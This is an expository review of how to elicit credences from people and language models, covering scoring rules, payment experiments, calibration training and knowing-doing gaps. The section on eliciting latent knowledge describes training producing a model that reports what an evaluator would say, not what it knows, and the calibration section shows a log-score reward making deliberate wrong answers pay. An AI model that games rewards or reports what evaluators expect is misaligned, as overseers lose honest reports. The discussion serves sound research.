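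The model may have a credence despite such differences, since the wording might distort its answer without changing the credence. The size of the differences matters more than their existence. If rewording moves a model's average report by 3 points and a falling barometer moves it by 30, one number per weather report describes the model well. If these effects are reversed, there is no stable credence for a payment rule to reward.

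### Wanting a prize that never arrives

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject bets and scoring rules as ways to elicit a model's beliefs because a model cannot receive the payment and might not care about money even if it could receive it.

Doubt about the payment does not by itself distort a report. Suppose a respondent thinks the experimenter will pay the prize with probability s, whatever she reports. Under the BSR, her chance of getting it is s times her chance of winning, and the honest report still maximizes that for any s above zero. When s is zero, every report is equally good, so if a model expects no prize, any honesty in its answer has to come from its training or instructions. The speaker in Jessica's dialogue concludes that the only incentives available are epistemic, meaning the aim of getting the answer right.

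Choices between bets might rest on a weaker assumption, because a model that doesn't want the prize could still pick the option that would suit someone who did. Similarly, a woman who never gambles can tell a friend whether to bet on rain or take a lottery with a 65% chance of the same prize. The experimenter then has to assume that the model is a competent adviser, which she can partly check with lotteries whose chances she states. The next section covers experiments on whether describing a payment changes a model's reports.

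A respondent who wants the prize should also prefer a 70% chance of it to a 60% chance. A capable model will almost certainly recognize that 70% is better when the prompt states both numbers, but it might still decline to bet because it has learned to discourage gambling.

Healy's definition of credence also requires that the respondent find the same chance of winning exactly as good as the bet, whatever the size of the prize. If a model switches from the rain bet to the lottery at 61% when the prize is £10 but at 50% when it is £1 million, the switch point measures something besides credence. Few experimenters could afford to run that test with people, but a prompt to a model can describe any sum.

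### Treating each task alone

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved in 2018 that paying for one randomly chosen task is essentially the only payment scheme that keeps answers honest when the experimenter makes a single assumption about respondents. The assumption is that they always welcome getting an option they prefer on one task if the other tasks stay the same. The Copenhagen students violated it when they made sure that exactly one of their two tasks would pay, because they cared about how the tasks combined.

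Models can satisfy the assumption that respondents answer each question in isolation more easily than people can, since a model in a fresh context has no earlier answers to coordinate with. The assumption becomes doubtful when one prompt contains a whole price list, or when an assistant keeps notes between conversations. A model's credence can also vary between fresh contexts, but having the model reason once and asking each question in a separate continuation of that reasoning avoids this.

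### When the prize is worth more in the rain

A £10 note is worth more to a woman who will need a taxi home if it rains. Let v₁ be what the prize adds to her utility if it rains, and v₀ what it adds if it stays dry. A bet on rain is worth p·v₁ to her. A lottery that wins with chance m, whatever the weather, is worth m[p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀]. Setting the two equal gives

m/(1 − m) = [p/(1 − p)] × (v₁/v₀).

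This is the formula for her best report under the BSR, now derived for her matching probability.

Suppose she is indifferent when m is 0.6. If she values the prize equally in both kinds of weather, her credence in rain is 0.6. But her credence is 0.5 if the prize is worth one and a half times as much to her in rain as in dry weather, 0.75 if it is worth half as much, and 0.9 if it is worth a sixth as much.

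Offering her more bets doesn't help. Let u₁ and u₀ be her utility for money in the rain and on a dry day. A bet that pays x if it rains and y if it doesn't is worth

p·u₁(x) + (1 − p)·u₀(y).

If an observer thinks her credence is some other number q, strictly between 0 and 1, he can replace u₁ with (p/q)·u₁ and u₀ with [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]·u₀. Each bet keeps the same value because the q's cancel, so both descriptions predict the same choice from every set of bets. Savage proved that if a person's preferences are consistent enough, only one set of credences fits them. That uniqueness depends on his assumption that each prize is worth the same in every state of the world.

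New evidence doesn't settle the matter either. If a falling barometer doubles the odds implied by her credence, it also doubles the odds implied by her matching probability under each of these explanations. Her bets therefore show the factor by which the barometer changed her odds, but not her initial credence.

Bets alone cannot separate a respondent's credence from how much she values the prize in each outcome, so an observer needs other evidence, such as her reported credence. If she reports a credence of 0.5 in rain but bets as though it were 0.6, an observer who trusts the report concludes that the prize is worth one and a half times as much to her in the rain. The speaker in Jessica's seminar takes this approach, inferring a model's utility function from its reported beliefs and its decisions. An observer who instead assumes the prize is worth the same to her in either case concludes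 that her report is false, and her choices cannot show which observer is right.

With a model, an experimenter can try to set the credence herself. In a fresh context, she tells the model that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, then finds its switch point. If it switches at 78%, the odds at the switch point are about 1.5 times the forecaster's odds, so v₁/v₀ is about 1.5. If the model later switches at 60% on a real weather report, she can divide the odds by 1.5 and infer a credence of 0.5. She has to assume that the model adopts the forecaster's number and that v₁/v₀ is the same in both prompts. Repeating the test at 30% and 50% would at least show whether the ratio is constant.

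A language model plausibly meets this assumption for rain, since it has no stake in the weather. The assumption is less plausible for events that matter to a user, such as whether her business will succeed. Developers train assistants to be agreeable, so a model may find winning more attractive when the news is also good.

The extreme case is a prize that is worthless if the event occurs. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her afterwards for accuracy. The firm could not pay her if it went bankrupt, so v₁ is zero and her best report is zero, whatever she believes. Questions about global catastrophes have the same problem. Asking a model whether its developer will shut it down would too, if the model took the promised reward seriously.

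### Events that nobody can check

A scoring rule needs the outcome because the outcome links the payment to the respondent's credence. If the payment depended only on the report, the same report would earn the most for everyone, whether they thought rain was certain or impossible. Under the QSR, a high report pays more only if the event happens, so only people who think the event is likely have a reason to give one.

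The experimenter doesn't have to check every answer. Lehmann notes that a scoring rule keeps its properties when the respondent has only some chance of being scored. A researcher could ask how likely ten studies are to replicate and pay for accuracy even if only one of them will be repeated.

The chance of a check must not depend on the true answer, though. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.3 that a program contains a hidden bug, and her employer pays her by the QSR only if he finds out whether it does. A bug has a 60% chance of causing a crash that reveals it. If there is no bug, an audit has a 20% chance of establishing this. Her best report has odds of (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.29, so she reports 0.56. Being three times as likely to be paid if there is a bug has the same effect on her report as a prize worth three times as much in that case.

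Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms for questions whose answers nobody can check. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. It asks each person for her own answer and what share of other people she expects to give each answer. Suppose the question is whether fusion will supply most of the world's electricity in 2150. If 30% of people say yes and the average predicted share is 20%, everyone who said yes scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If 70% say no and the average prediction is 78%, everyone who said no scores log(0.70/0.78), or about −0.11. These averages are geometric means, so they need not add up to 100%. A further term penalizes inaccurate predictions.

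The rule rewards answers that are more common than people expected. A woman who believes in fusion takes her own opinion as evidence that others share it, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Her honest answer therefore has the higher expected score. As Healy states the theorem, honesty is an equilibrium in a large group if people's opinions are evidence about one another in the same way for everyone. This guarantee is weaker than a scoring rule's because it holds only if the other respondents are honest too.

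Lehmann finds the evidence that such mechanisms work sparse and weak, and attributes this to their complexity. He is more positive about a simpler scheme that rewards people for predicting what a group of skilled forecasters would say. In a study of 1,284 people recruited online, those rewarded this way made more accurate forecasts than those with no reward for accuracy.

Applying the truth serum to one language model is difficult because runs on the same prompt share the same parameters and evidence, so no run has a private opinion that the others lack. In *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, Goel (2023) says that the theory does not carry over directly, since it assumes agents who make their own observations and may misreport them strategically. Goel borrowed the idea to choose among a model's possible answers, picking the one whose probability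 rises most when the question comes before it. This raised the accuracy of the older GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models by up to 24 percentage points on a benchmark of popular misconceptions, but it doesn't elicit a credence.

### Training a system to say what it knows

Developers most want honest answers to questions they cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why scoring rules don't provide them. A scoring rule needs the true outcome, which the developers don't have. It also takes the respondent's preferences as given and rewards honesty in the situation at hand. Similarly, an auction reveals what an object is worth to a bidder only because the winner really receives it. In ordinary use, nobody rewards a model for its answers. The developers therefore need training that shapes the model's goals so that it stays honest without a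 reward.

Suppose researchers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using examples simple enough for an engineer to label without error. The resulting model might report its credence that the code is correct, or its credence that the engineer would call the code correct. Both kinds of model earn the same score on every training example, under any scoring rule. They differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the second kind will report a high credence even if it has found the bug.

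Friedl and colleagues, whose version of the example uses verdicts instead of probabilities, prove that training can produce the model that predicts the engineer even if every label is right. The proof assumes that training judges only behavior, not internal states, that it does not favor one equally capable system over another, and that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside the training examples. If the evaluator also makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable system will learn to predict the evaluator. The proof with perfect labels shows that a dishonest system is possible but gives no estimate of how likely one is.

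Their side remark that no scoring rule can elicit the single value a respondent thinks most likely is too strong. They cite a 2014 proof by Heinrich, but it concerns continuous quantities such as temperature. When the possible answers form a short list, paying £1 for the right answer and nothing for the others elicits the one the respondent thinks most likely, as Healy's slides show.

### Whether a model has credences

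Philosophers disagree about whether a model has a belief for these methods to find, partly because they disagree about what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish mentalists, who think a credence is a real state of mind that combines with a person's desires to cause behavior, from behaviorists, who include many economists and think it is a number that an observer derives from consistent choices. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean the mentalist kind, because they want insight into how the model works and seldom use its choices as evidence.

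On the mentalist view, Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Credences might best explain how a model navigates a space described in text, but learned patterns in language might explain it too. Researchers can also train a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activations, to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. They reply that this would also work if the activations encoded something like a desire that happened to correlate with truth.

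They also doubt that the usual methods would measure a model's credences, even if it had them. The spread of repeated answers depends on the temperature and on how the software samples tokens. Using a temperature of 1 and the full distribution removes that distortion, but nobody has explained why the spread should then match a credence. Token probabilities are hard to convert into credences because they apply to words rather than claims. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, no obvious rule combines them into one degree of belief.

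Herrmann and Levinstein are more hopeful and propose looking for beliefs inside the model, where researchers can see every activation. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy requires it to be mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence requires it to respect logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.
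- Uniformity requires it to work in the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use requires the model to rely on it when producing its output.

No single condition is enough. In earlier work, the pair tested probes that told true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes had found a feature that matched truth only in the original sentences. Coherence alone doesn't rule out such features, since "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as "this is true".

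Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and David Lewis, hold that a respondent has a belief if attributing it best makes sense of the respondent's behavior, so they see no need to look inside. The interpreter has to be charitable and assume that most of the respondent's beliefs are true or reasonable and that they fit together. People have explained one another's behavior this way for most of history. A commenter on Jessica's post gives the example of the economist John Rust, who worked out Harold Zurcher's rule for replacing bus engines from Zurcher's choices alone. Smolin and Wilder similarly look for one hidden number that predicts a model's answers.

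The taxi example exposed the weakness of this view. If a credence is whatever best explains the choices, and several pairs of credence and utility explain them equally well, we have to choose a pair by charity or convention. Herrmann and Levinstein also object that a model's behavior is too limited to support an interpretation. This objection is less convincing now than in 2024, because researchers study agents that question patients and make medical decisions. But observing more choices cannot separate credence from utility unless something else fixes one of them, so evidence from inside a model would be useful even to an interpretationist.

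The most radical skeptics deny that the answers mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. On this view, a model that outputs "70%" has not asserted anything about rain, so a false answer cannot be a lie. The output could still be informative, as a thermometer's reading is. An experimenter who accepted the argument could still test whether the model's numbers match the weather and predict its choices.

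## Paid and unpaid reports in people and models

An unpaid question relies on the respondent to be honest without an incentive. Researchers have compared paid and unpaid reports by how close they come to the truth, how well they predict the respondent's own choices, and how long they take to collect. Whether payment helps depends on which of these measures they use.

### What payment changes in people

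According to Burdea and Woon, laboratory studies show that reports paid by a proper scoring rule predict people's own behavior better than unpaid reports do, but are no closer to the truth. They cite two surveys and a comparison of methods by Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015).

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a student in a cooperation game thinks there is a 30% chance that her partner will cooperate, when 60% of players do. Without payment, she says 60% because it sounds less cynical. Her report happens to be accurate, but it doesn't explain why she refused to cooperate. If payment gets her to say 30%, her report becomes less accurate but a better guide to her choice. Charness and colleagues credit a reviewer with distinguishing the most accurate estimate of the truth from the belief that may have influenced a choice.

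Stated beliefs don't fully explain people's choices. Charness and colleagues cover one set of games in which players chose among three moves. Players made the best move given their stated beliefs 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about a third of the time if they had chosen at random.

In Burdea and Woon's online study, the flat-fee group received 20 cents per belief, and the matching and BSR groups earned 24 and 27 cents on average. The amounts were similar, so the groups differed mainly in whether the payment depended on the answer. Participants reported beliefs about chance events such as die rolls, about factual statements (for example, that West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy), and about how well other participants knew those facts.

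The flat fee took the least time, and the three groups were equally accurate on average about the chance events. The paid methods improved accuracy about chance events only for the less educated participants. On the other questions, the flat-fee group gave the most reports of exactly 50%, followed by the matching group and then the BSR group.

Burdea and Woon think that incentives made people work out a belief instead of falling back on 50%. Fewer reports of 50% are not in themselves an improvement, because the instructions defined 50 as total uncertainty, and a person who knows nothing about West Virginia should report 50. The better evidence is that reports under the BSR were more likely to differ from 50% in the right direction.

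### The case for the unpaid question

An unpaid question is quick and cheap, and it has no payoff table to misread. In Pittsburgh, showing respondents the payoff figures of the binarized scoring rule (BSR) more than doubled the rate of false reports. Risk aversion also gives respondents no reason to distort an unpaid report. Charness and colleagues conclude that complex payment methods do not systematically outperform unpaid questions, and they suspect that complexity is the reason.

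The main reply is that equal accuracy about dice doesn't show that people are equally honest about everything. People have no reason to lie about a die, so such questions mostly test arithmetic. Payment should matter most when people want to look good or justify their actions, and the evidence on predicting people's own choices is more relevant to those cases. Burdea and Woon think the complex methods aren't worth the trouble for easy or familiar quantities, but may be for hard ones, such as beliefs about what other people know.

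Charness and colleagues conjecture that simple payments would do better than either. Under the frequency method, for example, an experimenter asks how many of ten players will cooperate and pays a fixed prize for an exactly correct guess. A respondent who thinks each player will cooperate independently with probability p does best by guessing the most likely number, which is seven when p is between 7/11 and 8/11 (about 0.64 and 0.73). If p is 0.7, a guess of seven wins 26.7% of the time, eight wins 23.3% and six wins 20.0%.

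Experimenters can ask a participant to guess how often an event will happen and pay a single prize for a correct guess. The instructions fit in one sentence, and the participant's attitude to risk doesn't matter because there is only one prize. A wrong guess also costs her more than a small error does under the binarized scoring rule (BSR). But her answer gives only a range for her probability p, and the method needs a repeated event, so it is better suited to predicting how many of ten players will make a certain choice than whether it will rain on a particular day. Charness and colleagues found very few studies that compared simple payments with unpaid questions.

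### Payoffs described to a model

Researchers who run economic experiments on language models disagree on whether to mention payment. Of the 12 published studies reviewed in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), four described a hypothetical payment, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks.

Wang and colleagues gave four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama and Qwen) 25 decisions in each of 100 simulated sessions. In the risk task, the model divided 100 points between two assets, each equally likely to be the one that paid out, and the return per point changed from round to round. In the social task, it divided the points between itself and another person. The researchers scored how consistent the choices were on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all 25 choices.

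In the original prompt, the researchers told the model that one randomly chosen decision would determine its payoff. Removing this statement did not substantially change consistency. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.004 in the risk task, a statistically significant but tiny drop.

Even that small change may not come from the payment. In the risk task, adding payment also changed the prompt's wording from solutions "that you like most" to solutions that "maximize your payoff". The social task used "that you like most" in both prompts, so it better isolates the effect of payment. The scores also left little room for payment to help, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek already scored between 0.994 and 1.000 with it.

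Larger stakes made Qwen less consistent. When the researchers multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000, its consistency score in the risk task fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. A respondent who cared more about larger sums would have no reason to contradict itself more often. The larger numbers may have been harder for a small model to handle, and the worked example in the prompt still used returns of 80 and 20 cents per point.

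Experimenters pay people to encourage them to report their beliefs truthfully. Wang and colleagues argue that models are less likely than people to report untruthfully, but they still recommend describing the usual payment so that results can be compared with human experiments. Their experiments can't test this claim about models, because the prompt stated the 50% chance and the model had no belief to report. Yamin and colleagues doubt that models report so truthfully, since training may teach them to state distorted probabilities.

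Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested whether offering language models money improves their performance. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. Accuracy was 68.1% when the researchers told the models there was no payment and 68.6% when they offered 50 cents per correct answer. When they also told the models to act as human participants, accuracy was 68.6% with and without payment. With a neutral prompt, it was 68.5%.

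This comparison is cleaner, because the two main prompts differed only in the sentences about payment. With 3,680 answers per prompt, an average gain of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. The models also had room to improve, as they solved only 25% of the sudokus and counted the zeros correctly 27% of the time. (Some of the p-values in the paper's tables are greater than 1, which is impossible, so the raw percentages are the safer guide.)

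Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust, because each question triggers a fixed computation. That claim is too strong for models that reason before they answer, since they can vary how much they reason. The researchers capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, so a model that responded to the offer by reasoning for longer might have reached the limit. The experiment also measured correct answers rather than reported probabilities, and a model could solve sudokus equally well with and without payment but still report a different probability of rain when offered payment.

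Yamin and colleagues described a squared-error penalty on stated probabilities, which left most models' reports unchanged. This result is ambiguous because such a penalty rewards honesty. A model's report would stay the same if it ignored payoffs, but also if it responded to payoffs and was already reporting its credence.

A payment that rewards exaggeration would distinguish models that follow the payoffs from models that ignore them. If a report of probability r for rain pays £r if it rains and £(1 − r) if it doesn't, a model with a credence of 0.7 should report 1 if it follows the payoffs and 0.7 if it ignores them. Few people in Healy's preliminary data moved their reports to the extremes under such a rule.

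### A betting game with invented coins

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, reports the most favorable result for in-prompt payoffs. Three models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the control runs they predicted only yes or no. In the betting runs they started with a million "LLMCoin" and also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. Each condition had nine runs of 600 predictions.

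The betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and the control runs 79.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). In the first round, the betting runs were less accurate than the control runs (75.3% against 79.4%). The models received feedback on which predictions had been right after each of the first three rounds. From the first round to the fourth, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points in the betting runs and 2.9 in the control runs, a significant difference (p = 0.011).

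The two prompts differed in more than the payoff. Todasco told the models in the control runs that they were careful forecasters who should get as many predictions right as possible, and told those in the betting runs that they were expert gamblers who hoped to earn a lot of coins. Only the models in the betting runs had to state a stake and received an updated balance after each round. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

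A simple strategy also explains much of the learning. Four of the six models got at least 90 of the 100 questions right, and the other two got 22 and 38. Always predicting success for the strong four and failure for the weak two would have been right 86% of the time. The betting runs moved towards this strategy, predicting success 97 to 98% of the time for the strong models and about 30% of the time for the weak two. The control runs predicted success for the weak two almost half the time.

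Todasco considers the stakes more important than the gain in accuracy because they showed how confident the models were. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and those with more than 40,000 coins were right 99% of the time (168 of 170). But stakes could also grow between rounds because the models had more coins to bet. The total staked in a round could not exceed the model's balance, which rose from one million to an average of 4.3 million before the last round. Accuracy also rose over these rounds, so part of the relationship between stakes and accuracy may come from comparing early rounds with late ones.

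The game did not reward graded stakes either. To maximize its average balance, a model should have bet the maximum on its safest predictions until its coins ran out, and one coin on each of the rest. Graded stakes make sense for a bettor who also wants to avoid large losses, so it is hard to convert a stake into a probability without knowing the model's attitude to risk. The study also has no group that stated a percentage instead of betting, so it can't show that betting reveals confidence better than an unpaid question.

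### Rewarding honest confidence in training

A reward in training can change a model's reports whether or not the model wants anything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that scores whole answers. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer is not penalized however confident the model sounds, so this reward teaches it to guess.

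In their version, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of how sure it is, and states its confidence r. A program checks the answer and pays

1 − (1 − r)² if it is correct,
−r² if it is wrong.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p² − (r − p)².

The reward is highest when r = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model has no incentive to give a worse answer, just as the student on the multiple-choice test had none when the QSR paid at most £1.

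The logarithmic score is proper too, but it can reward wrong answers when developers add it to a reward for correctness. It adds log r if the answer is right and log(1 − r) if it is wrong, so an honest report earns on average

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

A model with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports a confidence of 0, it scores 0. The deliberate wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

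The problem arises because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. A developer can reduce it by giving more weight to correctness. With ten times the weight, giving up yields a higher expected reward only when p is below about 0.0001, but no finite weight removes the problem. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough for every p. Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scores also work if the reward for correctness is large enough.

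The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required combining facts from several paragraphs. For many of the questions, they first removed some of the necessary paragraphs. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. The last column of the table gives the average calibration error on six other sets of questions, which covered trivia, science and mathematics.

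| Version of the model | Correct answers | Calibration error | Error on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, prompted to analyze its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| The same, prompted to skip the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |

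The calibration reward lowered the error far more than prompting did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34, but the model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Its accuracy was only slightly lower. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the calibration reward lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same number of correct answers.

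A model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is correct 62% of the time would have no calibration error if it reported 62% for every question. Its Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, only a little better. The ordinarily trained model scored 0.37, exactly what it would get by reporting 100% every time. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering the model's confidence to its typical success rate, and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

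Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used the Brier score without reinforcement learning. After the model has written its answer, their program reads the probability it gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100%, then averages the squared errors those confidences would produce, weighted by the model's probabilities. Training reduces that average. Li and colleagues prove that the average is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Since the score applies only to the stated confidence, training does not reward worse answers.

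The results varied between models. Averaged over five sets of questions, the calibration error of a Llama model fell from 0.28 to 0.11 and that of a Ministral model from 0.44 to 0.19. A Qwen model's error fell only from 0.38 to 0.29, and on school mathematics it didn't change.

### A belief revealed or a habit learned

Experimenters pay a person by a scoring rule to elicit a credence the person already has, whereas training changes the model itself. A well-calibrated model may have learned to express information it already had, or it may have learned which probability is usually right for a certain kind of question.

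Some evidence suggests that information about which answers were right was present in the model before calibration training. The ordinarily trained model stated almost the same confidence for everything, so its stated confidence was uninformative, but Damani and colleagues also looked at the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answers. On the paragraph questions, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time. For the calibration-trained model's stated confidence, the figure was 69%.

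The results for mathematics are less clear. The token probabilities did hardly better than chance, at 52%, while the calibration-trained model reached 67%. A probe on the ordinary model's activations reached 65%, so the activations might already have contained the information. But Yamin and colleagues caution that researchers train such probes on correct answers, which adds outside information, so a probe's output may not be a belief of the model.

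Li and colleagues trained models to state their confidence as a percentage, then asked them to rate it as "high", "medium" or "low". The models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than models trained by other methods. A habit of producing particular digits would not explain this, but a general habit of sounding less sure about certain kinds of question would.

Performance on new subjects suggests the opposite. The calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model rose from 0.03 to 0.21 outside its training material. The researchers also asked it the same question many times and added up its confidence in the different answers, only one of which could be right. The total, which should be at most 1, was close to 1 on the paragraph questions but often higher on other subjects, so there the model was judging each answer separately instead of dividing its confidence among them.

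A habit learned from feedback can still become a belief. Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes how much confidence to place in a falling barometer, and they still have beliefs about rain. It matters whether a trained model also uses the confidence it has learned to state when it makes decisions, such as whether to bet on its own answer. The calibration reward doesn't require this, since it depends only on the answer and the stated confidence.

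Training a model to report its credences more accurately may also change those credences, so the trained model's reports may not show what the original model believed. An experimenter can test for this by comparing the two models' choices between bets in fresh contexts. If the choices match but the stated probabilities differ, training probably changed only the reporting. If the choices differ too, the new reports may be honest, but they describe the trained model's credences.

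## Knowing the optimal report without giving it

When a prompt describes a scoring rule, the model has to work out which report earns the most and then give that report. A model could correctly write that reporting its credence gives the best chance of winning, and still report a different number.

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model holds or states the right information about a task but doesn't act on it. Yamin and colleagues' squared-error experiment could not detect such a gap, because a model could answer without considering which estimate the penalty favored.

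### Three questions about one urn

Deriving the best report, recognizing the best payoffs and giving the best report are separate abilities, and a model could have one without the others. No published study appears to have tested all three with a scoring rule. The experiment proposed below would test them with one urn and the binarized scoring rule.

The experimenter tells the model that someone has emptied three bags of balls into an urn, and that the bags held 10 balls (6 red), 14 balls (2 red) and 16 balls (4 red). The chance of drawing red is 30%, since 12 of the 40 balls are red, but she leaves out the 30% because the model could copy it. A model that wrongly averages the shares of red in the three bags will get 33%, so that mistake is easy to spot.

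She then asks three questions, each in a fresh context:

- To test deriving, she states the rule and asks which report gives the best chance of the prize. The answer is 30%.
- To test recognizing, she doesn't mention reports. She offers eleven pairs of lottery tickets, as Danz and colleagues did with people, most of whom missed the best pair.
- To test reporting, she states the rule and asks for the probability of red.

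These are the eleven pairs. The model sees only the first two columns, with the rows in random order.

| Chance of the prize if red | Chance of the prize if not red | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 70% |
| 19% | 99% | 75% |
| 36% | 96% | 78% |
| 51% | 91% | 79% |
| 64% | 84% | 78% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 84% | 64% | 70% |
| 91% | 51% | 63% |
| 96% | 36% | 54% |
| 99% | 19% | 43% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% |

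Because of the flat-payoff problem, the experimenter should count how often the model finds the exact row. Guessing would find it 9% of the time.

As with the squared-error penalty, an honest report is weak evidence that the model used the rule. A correct derivation is weak evidence too, since the model may simply remember that honesty is best under scoring rules. The experimenter can deal with both problems by repeating the test with an unfamiliar rule that halves the squared error when the ball is red. With a report of r, the chance of winning is then

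0.3[1 − ½(1 − r)²] + 0.7[1 − r²],

which is highest at r = 0.3/1.7, or about 18%. A model that relies on memory will answer 30% to the deriving question, and a model that calculates will answer 18%.

If the model works out that 18% is the optimal report but reports 30%, this may not be a flaw. The question was how likely a red ball is, and many developers would prefer a model that gives the true answer even when a false one pays more.

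### A button game

The clearest measurement of the knowing-doing gap comes from a different task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had models play a bandit game, in which a player presses one of several buttons at each step and receives a random reward. Each button has its own average reward, which the player doesn't know. To do well over 50 steps, the player has to try unfamiliar buttons and also return to good ones.

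A standard algorithm for this game, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score and presses the button with the highest score. In the version that Schmied and colleagues illustrate, the score is the button's average reward so far plus √(1/n), where n is the number of times the player has pressed it, so an untried button has an infinite score. A button with an average of 0.5 after four presses scores 1.0, and a button with an average of 0.2 after one press scores 1.2, so the algorithm presses the button it has tried less.

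The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, to write out this algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games and counted the reasoning at a step as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. By this measure, the reasoning was correct 87% of the time in their main text and 89% in an appendix. But the model pressed the right button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it made what they call a greedy choice, pressing the button with the highest score among those it had already tried.

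It is unclear whether the 21% and 58% are shares of all steps or only of steps with correct reasoning. If they are shares of all steps, the model acted on its correct reasoning about 24% of the time, which is still low.

Under these definitions, a greedy choice differs from the right one only while some button is untried. The gap therefore comes mostly from one mistake, returning to a familiar button when the algorithm would pick an untried one. A model that makes this mistake early can repeat it for dozens of steps in the same game, so the percentages exaggerate the number of separate failures. When the researchers made the models try every button first, Gemma 2 27B came close to the algorithm's results.

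The size of the gap also depends on how much the model knows. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B. The model's reasoning was correct at only 13.7% of steps, and it chose the right button at 41.6% of those steps. Most of its failures came from not finding the right answer.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that earlier evidence for the gap does not show how much it hurts performance, because a fair comparison needs a reference player that lacks the same information as the model. The urn test avoids this problem because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

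### Computing a mixture and choosing one action

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Six models played a version of matching pennies, a game in which Row wants the two players' choices to match and Column wants them to differ. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right, with Top matching Left and Bottom matching Right. Column earns a base prize when the choices match and twice that when they differ. Row earns the base prize when they differ, twice that for Bottom and Right, and k times the base prize for Top and Left.

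Suppose Row plays Top with probability q. Column then expects 2 − q base prizes from Left and 1 + q from Right. These are equal when q is one half, and at any other value Column can profit by favoring one side. Row should therefore play Top with probability one half however large k is, and Column should choose Left with probability 1/k.

When k was 8, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies after reasoning, close to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. In a random sample of replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 in Column's role computed the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

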